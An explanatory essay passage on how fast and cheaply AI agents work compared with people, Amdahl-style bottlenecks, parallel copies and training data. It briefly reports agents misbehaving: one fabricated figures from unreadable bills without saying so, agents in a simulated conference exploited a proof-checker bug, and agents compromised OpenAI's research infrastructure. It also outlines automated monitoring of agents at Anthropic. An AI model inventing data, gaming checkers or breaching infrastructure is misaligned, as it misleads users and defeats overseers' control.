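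These tests were run too early to include GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which OpenAI and Anthropic had released by November. The figures for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra may therefore already understate what the best agents can do.

Agents are much faster than people on computer tasks that take people an hour or more. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) includes 108 longer workflows, such as filing an expense claim from a pile of receipts, emails and bank records. The median time for a person to do one is about 1.6 hours. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on 52 of these tasks, and at a high reasoning setting it took an average of 15 minutes per task, about a sixth of the human time.

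However, Astra's score of 75% on these tasks includes credit for partly finished work. Such scores can be much higher than the share of tasks an agent fully completes. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent in the original *OSWorld 2.0* tests, scored 55% with partial credit but fully completed only 21% of the tasks. Someone who wants a finished expense claim would also have to spend time finding and fixing what the agent missed.

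In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) report the largest measured lead. They hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and gave the same tasks to four agents available in 2025. On tasks that both a person and an agent completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an open-source agent cost $0.94 with one model and $2.39 with another.

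The agents' work was worse, with success rates 32.5% to 49.5% below those of the freelancers. One agent that couldn't read scanned bills made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Another had trouble reading the company reports it was given and searched the web for others. Inventing a number is quicker than finding it, but limiting the time comparison to successful tasks should remove most such cases.

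| Study | Human time per task | How the agents worked | Agent's time as a multiple of a person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | 5 seconds | Screens, some with access to page structure | 3.6 to 21.5 |
| Abhyankar and colleagues, 2025 agents | A couple of minutes | Screens | Ten or more |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, OSWorld | About 2 minutes | Screens | About 0.8 |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, OSWorld 2.0 | About 1.6 hours | Screens | About 0.16, with unfinished work |
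| Wang and colleagues | Not stated | Mostly code | About 0.12 |

### Clicks, code and work per decision

A natural explanation for the disagreement is that agents lose time when they click through screens designed for people and gain it when they write code or call other software directly. A short script can clean ten thousand rows in one go, unlike a person with a mouse. Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation well, since their agents used programs for 93.8% of the work, even for slides and logos, while the freelancers worked in Excel, PowerPoint and similar applications.

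But working through a screen can't be enough on its own to make agents slow. Astra and Opus 5 used only screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and they still kept pace with people on two-minute tasks, while Astra was several times faster on the long ones.

Guan and colleagues' tests also count against a simple version of the explanation, because access to a page's structure didn't reliably save time. GPT-5 mini took 21.5 times as long as a person with only the screen, and 7.2 times as long with a text description of the page. GPT-5.4 was faster with only the screen, at 5.5 times the human time against 7.9 with the description. Tools that act on the page's structure raised success rates, but for most models they were slower than the text description. Abhyankar and colleagues found that producing a description of a desktop application took 3 to 26 seconds, before the model had even read it. But reading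 a page's structure is different from writing a program to do the job. None of these studies gave one agent the same tasks twice, once with only a screen and once with only code, so the explanation hasn't been tested directly.

The amount of work an agent does per call to the model seems to matter more than whether it uses the screen or code. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this by limiting Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, to one action per call. Its score stayed at 91.6%, but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. The same effect appears in two runs of one spreadsheet task, both done through the screen. In one run, Astra entered a formula row by row, which took seven steps and 97 seconds. In the other, it filled the whole column with a single formula and saved the file, which took two steps and 40 seconds.

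An agent gets the most done per model call when it writes code, since one call can produce a program that replaces hundreds of clicks. It gets the least done when it drags a slider, because when it overshoots, it has to call the model again for every correction.

The length of the task probably matters too. In a five-second task, people rely on quick perception and hand movements, and the agent's first reply may take longer than a person needs to finish. A task of an hour or more also involves a lot of reading, writing and deciding, which models do quickly. The agents in the table differ in age as well as task length, so the studies can't separate the effect of longer tasks from that of better models.

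### What the stopwatch misses

Most of these comparisons stop the clock when the agent stops, but the person who asked for the work still has to check it. Suppose the task takes a person *h* minutes and the agent *a*, that checking takes *c*, and that the agent succeeds in a fraction *s* of cases. If the check catches every failure and the person then redoes the job from scratch, the average total is

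*a* + *c* + (1 − *s*) × *h*.

That beats doing the job by hand only if *s* is greater than (*a* + *c*)/*h*.

An agent that works 8.5 times as fast as a person needs about seven minutes for a task that takes the person an hour. If a person then spends ten minutes checking the result and redoes the task when the agent has failed, using the agent saves time on average if it succeeds more than 28% of the time. At a 50% success rate, the task takes 47 minutes on average, so the speed advantage falls from 8.5 times to 1.3 times.

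Short tasks leave much less room for checking and failed attempts. On OSWorld, Astra took 89.5 seconds against 112 for a person. With only 15 seconds of checking, it would need to succeed 93% of the time to break even, but it fully completed 87% of its tasks. The average total would be 119 seconds, slightly longer than doing the task by hand, but the person would have to pay attention for only about 29 of those seconds and could do something else while the agent worked.

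That benefit disappears if somebody has to watch the agent. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes people who supervised a web agent called CowPilot and could step in when it went wrong. On standard tasks, the agent worked for 93 seconds on average and the person for 24. Participants gave a neutral answer when asked whether they had finished faster than they would have alone. They had to follow every step closely enough to intervene, which slowed the work down further.

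Wang and colleagues saw something similar among their freelancers, who were free to use AI tools. Those who handed single steps to AI worked 24.3% faster than those who used no AI. Those who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they spent so long checking and debugging. Only about a quarter of the freelancers used AI, and a quarter of those used it for whole tasks, so the 17.7% figure comes from about three people, who may also have been less skilled already.

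Counting only successes also makes agents look faster than they are, because it leaves out the time they spend on tasks they never finish and favours tasks that suit them. Guan and colleagues allow for the second problem by comparing each agent with human times on only the tasks that agent solved, so their human average differs from one agent to the next. They still leave out failed attempts, and GPT-5 mini failed more than half of its tasks when it had only the bare screen.

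The choice of human baseline can favour either the agents or the people. In Guan and colleagues' study, one person did every task twice and the researchers kept the shorter run, so the agents were compared with someone who had just practised. Cristescu and colleagues used people who had never seen the applications. These participants averaged two and a half minutes on the longer workflows and got only 61% of them right. An experienced office worker would presumably be quicker.

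People may also do more than the task requires. Two of the three freelancers who designed a landing page for Wang and colleagues made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, which none of the agents did. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) reports that agents usually reach the same main goal as people but skip side goals. They also skip checks. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes. Agents therefore save time partly by skipping work that a careful person would do.

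Success rates can also hide slowness. According to *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), many test programs take a screenshot and then pause everything until the agent replies. An agent that thinks for a minute can therefore get the same score as one that answers at once, even though in real use a ticket can sell out during that minute.

### Delays that users accept

Whether a slow agent is a problem depends on whether anyone is waiting for it. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Among 53 agents in use or in trials with real users, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had no set limit on response time.

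Most of these agents do background work. One prepares requests for insurance approval on behalf of clinicians, and another helps software engineers sort through incidents. In 15 of the 20 interviewed cases, the agent could work without anyone waiting for the answer, and some teams let requests pile up and processed them hourly or overnight. Teams whose agents took minutes said the agents were still ten times as fast as people. The teams reported this figure themselves, and their projects had all survived long enough to reach users, but it is close to the 8.5 times that Wang and colleagues measured.

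Pan and colleagues suggest that relaxed time limits let developers trade speed for reliability, which the teams named as their hardest problem. Only five of the 20 cases needed real-time answers, including voice agents, which must reply at the pace of conversation. For those teams, delay was the main obstacle.

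## Running many copies, and the work that cannot be hurried

When nobody is waiting for a particular answer, a company can make up for slow agents by running more of them. A trained model is a file of numbers, so any computer with enough memory can run a copy. Often one copy of the weights on a chip can serve many sessions at once, each with its own instructions and history, so adding a worker takes seconds. Genewein and colleagues point out that an operator can also copy everything a session holds in memory, so a thousand new sessions can start from the point that one had reached.

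As with the hundred train bookings, running more copies gets more jobs done in the same time, but it shortens a single job only if some of its steps don't depend on one another. Suppose any of 30 recent changes could have broken a program, and testing each one takes ten minutes. One agent might need five hours to find the change responsible, while 30 copies would find it in ten minutes. Nakamura describes a bug that was harder to divide among copies. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, fixed a driver by changing one line, but to find that line he needed 24 patches that added debugging information and 18 restarts. An AI did much of the analysis, though it repeatedly concluded that the problem was impossible to solve, and Torvalds had to keep the search going. In a search like this, each result helps to decide what to try next, so 18 copies couldn't simply do one restart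 each. A faster model would also have had to wait for every restart.

Research often includes both work that many copies can share and work that cannot be hurried. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which several agents worked in parallel on an open question in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents proposed and ran their own experiments, shared their findings and closed 97%. They worked a combined 800 hours, which would have taken a single agent 33 days without a break, and used about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

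### What limits the number of copies

The chip in the earlier example reads memory at 8 TB a second. For each token, it fetches 100 GB of weights and the stored results for the session's earlier tokens, called the KV cache. Suppose each session's cache takes up 10 GB. With one session, the chip fetches 110 GB per token and writes at most 73 tokens a second. With ten sessions, it fetches the weights once and all ten caches, or 200 GB in total, to write one token for each session, so each session gets 40 tokens a second. The chip's total throughput rises from 73 to 400 tokens a second, but each session slows by almost half. If the chip has 200 GB of memory, an eleventh session won't fit.

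More chips allow more sessions, but an operator who spreads one large model over many chips has to move data between them. Genewein and colleagues warn that moving the data can eventually take longer than the calculations, so each added chip contributes less.

Energy also limits how many sessions can run at once. If the chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, each of the ten sessions accounts for 150 watts. A million sessions would need 150 megawatts, and a billion would need 150 gigawatts, nearly a third of average electricity use in the United States. These figures are rough because a session waiting for a website uses little power and chips are becoming more efficient.

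For most users, price matters first. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a single run of one of the largest tasks in MirrorCode, a coding benchmark, cost $2,600 and kept an AI working for 19 days without human help. That is less than $6 an hour, but a thousand copies would cost about $137,000 a day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 worth of model time a day at the prices customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth.

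Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped by a factor of 5 to 13 per year since 2023. But the companies that build the data centres have to pay for them up front, and Epoch AI finds that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle is growing faster than their operating cash flow.

A 2020 estimate found that keeping chips improving at their historical rate takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues use this figure to illustrate how quickly the number of AI copies could still grow. If AI systems could do a researcher's job, a company could run about 20 times as many of them within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones, if enough chips were available to buy. They calculate that, on past trends, the same money would buy 18 times as many copies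 after a little more than a year, but they acknowledge that the trend includes growth in spending. Without that growth, their figures for better hardware and algorithms give a 4.5-fold increase per year, so the wait is closer to two years.

Coordination gets harder as a group grows. Ten agents on one project form 45 pairs that could interfere with each other, and a hundred form 4,950. It helps that copies can exchange information much faster than people can, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether a group of near-identical models gains anything beyond extra labor. Identical copies are also likely to share blind spots. If each attempt at a task has an independent 30% chance of success, ten attempts give a 97% chance that at least one works, but if all the copies fail for the same reason, the chance stays at 30%.

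Somebody also has to identify the attempt that worked. In the earlier example, an agent took seven minutes to do a task and a person took ten to check it. One agent already produces more than one person can check, so a second copy only adds to the unchecked work. If the task took three hours and the check still took ten minutes, one person could keep up with 18 agents.

Companies with very large numbers of agents leave most of the checking to software. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Software screens every action before the agent carries it out. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

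### Five times as many tokens, most of them reread

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many AI models, sorts its traffic into human, agentic and mixed. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens in August 2026 and people for 1.4 trillion, based on a seven-day average. Agents first overtook people in February. Since then, agent use had grown 14-fold and human use 2.8-fold.

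However, more than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts, which means that the models were rereading text they had already processed. This follows from the way agents work. If each step adds *m* tokens to the history and the agent sends the whole history to the model every time, then after *n* steps the model has received

*m* + 2*m* + … + *nm* = *m* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens, of which only *n* × *m* were new. The new share is therefore 2/(*n* + 1). It is about 15% after 12 steps and 4% after 50. One call-centre consultancy found that 96% of the input in its own agents' logs was old conversation, about what the formula gives for 50 steps.

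Without cached tokens, the agents' total falls from 7.3 trillion to at most 1.1 trillion, less than the human total. This comparison slightly understates the agents' relative use, because people's chats also involve some rereading and the reported figures don't include how much. OpenRouter is also only one platform, and it assigns customers to the three categories using a score based on signs like how often they call tools and how long they pause. The mixed category grew 4.7-fold over the same period and could include a lot of human or agent use.

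Reread tokens cost far less than new ones, so the total overstates what agents cost to run. But reread tokens still take up memory, which is scarce. Tom's Hardware reports that Micron, a large memory maker, expects shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028.

### Amdahl's law for a week's work

Amdahl's law, given earlier for extra processors, also covers any job in which only part of the work gets faster. If *p* is that part's share of the original time and *s* is how many times faster it has become, the whole job speeds up by

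*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a job takes a team 40 hours. Writing and analysis take 32 of them, and approvals, reviews and tests take the other eight, so *p*, the share of the work that agents can speed up, is 0.8. If agents do the writing and analysis 50 times as fast, that part takes 38 minutes and the whole job takes just over eight and a half hours, 4.6 times as fast as before. Doubling the agents' speed again would save only another 19 minutes. The approvals, reviews and tests would still take eight hours however fast the agents were, so the job can never run more than five times as fast as it did originally.

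| Share of the work sped up (*p*) | That part runs 5 times faster | 50 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 4.2 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 4.8 | 33.6 | 100 |

The team can do much better by reorganising the eight hours. Suppose six of them go to a colleague who reads every change and to tests that run one after another. If software does most of the reading and many copies of the tests run at once, those six hours may also shrink by a factor of 50. That would raise *p* to 0.95 and cut the whole job to two and three-quarter hours, 14.5 times faster than at the start, even though the agents are no faster. Running copies shortens the job here because the tests don't depend on each other.

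Researchers have to measure *p* by how long things took before the team used agents. In the first version of the reorganised week, with *p* at 0.8, the agents' work takes up only 7% of the new total time. Someone who timed the team afterwards might think the agents hardly mattered. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate in its own research to take up a growing share of people's effort.

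### More ideas than anyone can test

Research can hit the same limit when AI speeds up the search for hypotheses but not the experiments that test them. A lab that generates ten hypotheses a month can keep up if it can test ten. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses, the lab still tests ten, and its backlog grows by ten every month.

The lab could still gain by choosing a better ten to test. Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Google's AI co-scientist, told Buntz (2025), in *Google on how AI will extend researchers*, that the constraint was starting to shift from running experiments to choosing which ones to run. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders. Both views come from Google, which sells AI tools and so has little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

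Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) reports on a survey of 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia who work with digital tools. They said AI saved them roughly 11 hours a week, but they spent more than six hours checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. If the 11 hours don't already account for that work, the net saving is under five hours. Three-quarters of the workers felt more productive, but only 13% of organisations saw significant business gains. Glean, which sells workplace AI, sponsors the institute that ran the survey.

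### Code is not research speed

Some of the largest productivity figures come from AI companies' own engineers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Code is also only one part of research, and more code means more to review. The company says human code review has become a bottleneck and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

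Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have taken on. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes are useful, but they didn't give Anthropic its next model four years sooner, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

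Anthropic's other well-known figure is the share of research that Claude leads, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Mint. Here "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. The figure comes from a rating of internal work records, including Slack messages, and doesn't measure how quickly the work gets done. If all of that 26% had become instantaneous and nothing else had changed, research would be 1.35 times as fast. Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work, so other parts have probably sped up too. If the remaining 64% had also become twice as fast, research would be 2.4 times as fast, but Anthropic's index doesn't show whether that happened.

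OpenAI's count of agents' hours has the same limitation. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An hour in which an agent makes no progress still counts in full. Agents also still depend on people for longer tasks. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

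Estimates of the gain in research itself are lower than eightfold. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat smaller. In August, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

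The best outside estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff. They concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributes most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI's help with research. If only coding had sped up, and by a factor of 8, it would need to have made up about 57% of all the work for research to double in speed.

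The real value of *p* is hard for outsiders to know because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing what drives the speedup would give others a roadmap for going faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI is speeding up the research but it is hard to say exactly how much.

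### Timing developers with and without AI

People are poor judges of their own speed with AI, which is one reason to prefer controlled trials to polls. METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025 and described it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. Before the trial they expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

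Those tools are now far out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported early results in February 2026. Programmers who had also taken part in the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no gain. Many participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the cases where AI helped most. The same reluctance will make later trials harder to run. Neither trial covered people who direct dozens of agents at once. The first trial is still good evidence that a median answer of "four times as much" in a staff poll could be far from the true figure.

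### Which delays can software remove?

Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that could slow the development of more capable AI, and what might counter each one. They don't claim to know which will prove stronger in any of the seven cases.

| Friction | What might counter it |
|---|---|
| Too little good training data | Simulated data and data from the systems' own activity |
| Money, chips and energy run short | Income from AI, more efficient systems, new infrastructure |
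| Today's kind of neural network isn't enough | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Research gets harder as a field matures | Many more AI researchers and better-chosen experiments |
| Systems can't form new concepts beyond human ones | Large groups of systems, learning through interaction |
| Nobody can test superhuman ability fast enough | Automated tests, and AI help for human judges |
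| Governments or companies slow things down on purpose | Commercial and international competition |

Even a digital researcher that thinks faster than any person has to run experiments and wait for the results. Running more copies doesn't make a chemical reaction finish sooner, and experiments tend to get larger as a field advances.

Simulation can remove part of the wait, because where a good simulator exists, more computing power produces more trials in the same time. This suits digital environments well, since an agent can practise on a thousand copies of a website at once. It works less well for new organisms or long-term weather, which Genewein and colleagues say nobody can simulate precisely enough. Human behaviour is also difficult to hurry. A shop that wants to know whether a new design keeps its customers for a year has to wait a year or rely on a model of its customers.

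Automated checking also removes some of the waiting. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude has to make a small training program run faster while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude can change the code, run it, time it and try again without waiting for anyone. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so nobody should expect the same gain in real training.

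Checking that ordinary code is correct is harder than measuring how fast it runs. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code. When the company ran this review on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai and missed the rest.

Copies can also share ways to exploit a flaw in an automated checker, which can then approve wrong answers as quickly as right ones. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread, and other agents used it on problems they hadn't solved. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

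A deliberate slowdown is the only friction on the list that people choose. OpenAI tried a limited one in July 2026 after it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it tightened security for its Astra models, and over the following week the computing power allotted to them in the training runs it tracked fell by another 59%. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

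## What data AI systems can use, and what they cannot reach

A thousand copies of a model all have the same knowledge. Running more copies, or faster ones, doesn't help when none of them can get the information a job needs. AI systems get information in four ways.

| Kind of access | What goes in | How the system uses it | How a person's access compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Trillions of tokens of web pages, code, books and machine-written text | Training changes the model's weights | A person reads far less but needs far less |
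| Context window | Instructions, documents, search results, the session so far | The model consults the text while it works | A person reads more slowly but remembers the next day |
| Private accounts and logs | Email, files, calendars and records that a user opens | An agent searches them and reads what it finds | The owner can open everything but rarely rereads it |
| Simulated experience | Attempts at games, programs and practice tasks, with scores | Training favours whatever scored well | A person makes one attempt at a time, in real time |

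What a model learns in training stays in its weights. The context window is the text a model can process at once, and the model loses that text when the session ends unless a program saves it.

### Up to 200,000 years of reading

Someone who read 240 words a minute without ever stopping would get through 15 trillion tokens in

15 × 10^12 tokens × 0.75 words per token ÷ 240 words per minute ≈ 47 billion minutes,

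or about 89,000 years. Several developers now use that much text or more. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes a family of models whose largest member trained on 15.1 trillion tokens and four of whose smaller ones trained on about 22 trillion. The American company Arcee used 17 trillion for its largest model, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), while the Korean model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) used about 8.2 trillion. The Chinese developers behind the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) went well beyond 30 trillion. These are all open models. Companies with the leading closed models rarely publish such figures.

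Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts the number of words a child hears at 2 to 7 million a year, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) puts the total by age 13 at under 100 million.

| Learner | Amount of text | Time to read it nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| Child up to age 13 | Under 100 million words, mostly heard | Under 10 months |
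| Adult reading two hours a day for 60 years | 630 million words | 5 years |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0.4 trillion tokens | 2,400 years |
| A.X K2 (2026) | 8.2 trillion tokens | 49,000 years |
| K2-Horizon, largest model (2026) | 15.1 trillion tokens | 90,000 years |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 17 trillion tokens | 101,000 years |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 33 trillion tokens | 196,000 years |
| Qwen3 (2025) | About 35 trillion tokens | 208,000 years |

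DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text is therefore about 39,000 times what the devoted adult reader in the table would read in a lifetime, and at least 250,000 times what a child hears by 13.

However, token counts overstate how much there was to learn. The K2-Horizon team used software to generate about 10 trillion tokens of its training text. The company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. A reworded article gives a model another chance to learn the same facts but seldom adds new ones.

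### Copies that learn together

The chip in the earlier examples, which does four quadrillion operations a second, would need about 77 years working alone to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. The model uses 49 billion weights for each token, and training takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading because the chip also has to work out how to change each weight. To finish sooner, developers run many copies of the model side by side and give each copy different text.

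All the copies start with the same weights, *w*. Copy 1 reads its share and calculates a change, Δ₁, that would have improved its predictions, and the other copies do the same with theirs. The software then averages the changes:

new weights = *w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / *n*.

Every copy adopts the new weights before starting the next batch, so each one learns from text that only the others have processed. Averaging works because the copies start out identical, which gives each weight the same function in all of them.

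In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) argues that what a brain knows depends on the peculiarities of that brain, so nobody can copy one person's connections into another person's head. A student has to imitate the teacher's behaviour, and Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process". Thousands of copies of a digital model can study different data and pool what they learn. Hinton gives this as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

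In *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, an interview published by CEOInterviews, Hinton estimates that copies of a neural network with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they average their connection strengths. A person speaking at the 39 bits a second that Coupé and colleagues measured would have to talk for about 800 years to send as many. The copies would exchange the same number of bits even if they had learned nothing from the latest batch of text, so the figure doesn't measure how much knowledge they share.

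To illustrate the same advantage, Griffiths gives the example of being eaten by a tiger, which may not be a bad outcome for an intelligent system that has already passed its data to another copy.

Models in everyday use mostly have fixed weights while they work, so what an agent learns in one customer's session doesn't reach the agent in the next. To pass it on, the developer has to collect the experience and train the model again, or the agents have to communicate in words by leaving each other notes. Current products therefore don't match Bostrom's picture of a billion copies that all know what any one of them learned in the past hour.

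Pooling also gets harder when copies have been trained separately for a long time. The K2-Horizon team trained five specialist models from the same starting point, in areas such as search and scientific reasoning, and then combined their weights in a few minutes. The merged model kept most of each specialist's gains, but it had trouble with unfamiliar agent software and needed more training. DeepSeek also trained specialists, but it combined them by training a single student model to match the probabilities they gave to each possible next token.

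### More than a working week of text at once

Information about events after training can reach a model only through its context window. The user may paste it in, or the model may retrieve it through a web search. DeepSeek-V4's window holds a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, which would take a person 52 hours to read.

A window that large needs a lot of memory for the KV cache, which holds stored results for earlier tokens. DeepSeek cut this to a tenth of what its previous model needed for the same length, partly by compressing the stored results for several neighbouring tokens into one entry and then using only the entries that look relevant. The model keeps only the most recent text in full detail, so it has less detail about the start of a long document than the end.

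People forget most of a novel, but a month later they can usually say what it was about. A model given a novel in one session has no memory of it in the next unless someone supplies it again.

### What a user's login adds

Much of the information people need for everyday tasks, such as when their own flight leaves, isn't on the public web. Personal agents get this information through the user's accounts. OpenAI launched its version, called Dots, in September 2026 and opened it in December to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Fortune reported that Dots can browse, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, without being asked.

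The owner of an account can already see everything in it, but an agent can read it all much faster. Suppose a mailbox holds 20,000 emails of 150 words each. The owner would need 208 hours, or about five working weeks, to reread them. The emails come to 4 million tokens, which a model reading 20,000 tokens a second could process in a little over three minutes. They wouldn't all fit into a million-token window, so the agent would search the mailbox first and read only what it found. A search can miss an email that uses different words from the query, though the owner may remember it.

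A connected account also tends to expose more data than the job requires. An agent that needs one invoice may get permission to read the whole mailbox, including messages from people who never agreed to this. But it can't see what the user hasn't connected, and some steps still require the user. In Kawale's train booking, the agent had his travel details, but he had to enter the PIN himself.

When a company runs email agents for ten million users, each agent reads its own user's messages in its own context window. Those messages affect the model's shared weights only if the company also trains on them, so the company doesn't automatically have one model that has learned from ten million mailboxes. Whether it may train on the messages depends on its terms and on privacy law.

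### Experience made to order

The fourth source is experience that AI systems generate through their own practice, which doesn't depend on existing records. In the last stage of training, the K2-Horizon team had its specialist models act inside an isolated computer, use a search engine or talk to a simulated user. A checking program scored each result, and training made successful behaviour more likely. This stage took 4.7 days for the largest model. In an older example from Griffiths, AlphaGo, which beat one of the best human Go players in history, learned from several human lifetimes of simulated play.

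David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want AI systems to learn mainly from their own experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but can't take it far beyond what people already know. For example, a proof that no one has found isn't in any training text. Learning from experience doesn't have this limit, they argue, because a system produces better material to learn from as it improves. They cite AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

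Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, and to judge success by what happens in the world. A health assistant, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep instead of from a person's opinion of its advice.

AI's record since then supports the claim that systems can go beyond human text. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the result, which came with a machine-checked proof that the system could not have copied from a textbook. But mathematics is close to ideal for this approach, because a program can check a proof in seconds and at little cost. The health assistant has to wait weeks for each result and has only one user to learn from. It also can't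 safely test advice that might be bad, as AlphaGo could test a losing move.

### Does more data make a better learner?

Measured by word count alone, people learn far more efficiently than language models. In BabyLM, the contest that the figures for children come from, researchers try to narrow this gap by training models on no more than 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) describes the contest's fourth year, which keeps that limit and lets participants add pictures or feedback from a second model.

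Words are only part of what a child takes in, however. At eight bits a character, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text comes to about 10^15 bits. By Zheng and Meister's estimate, the cones of one eye could transmit that many in about a week. A child's experience looks small next to a training corpus partly because the usual measure covers only language. The comparison proves little about learning, though, because most of the visual signal is repetitive and much of it never reaches the brain.

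Griffiths adds that evolution has already given people something like a first round of training, which a language model has to do from scratch on text. He says developers tolerate inefficient learners because they can usually get more data, which is often easier than designing a better learner. A person's data is more or less fixed, so the only way to learn more is to use it better. Relying on more data works less well where data is scarce, as in cosmology or with a new user who will give up on an app that doesn't adapt quickly.

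*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents learn when their training text can't supply the answer. It used 20 invented text games with hidden rules, some deliberately perverse. In one, players earn promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch rather than by working hard. Players had five rounds of most games and ten rounds of the hardest five. The models' weights stayed fixed, so an agent could improve only by using its record of earlier rounds. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game through the same interface, without AI tools or code.

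| Player | Best score, out of 100 | Gain from early to late rounds |
|---|---|---|
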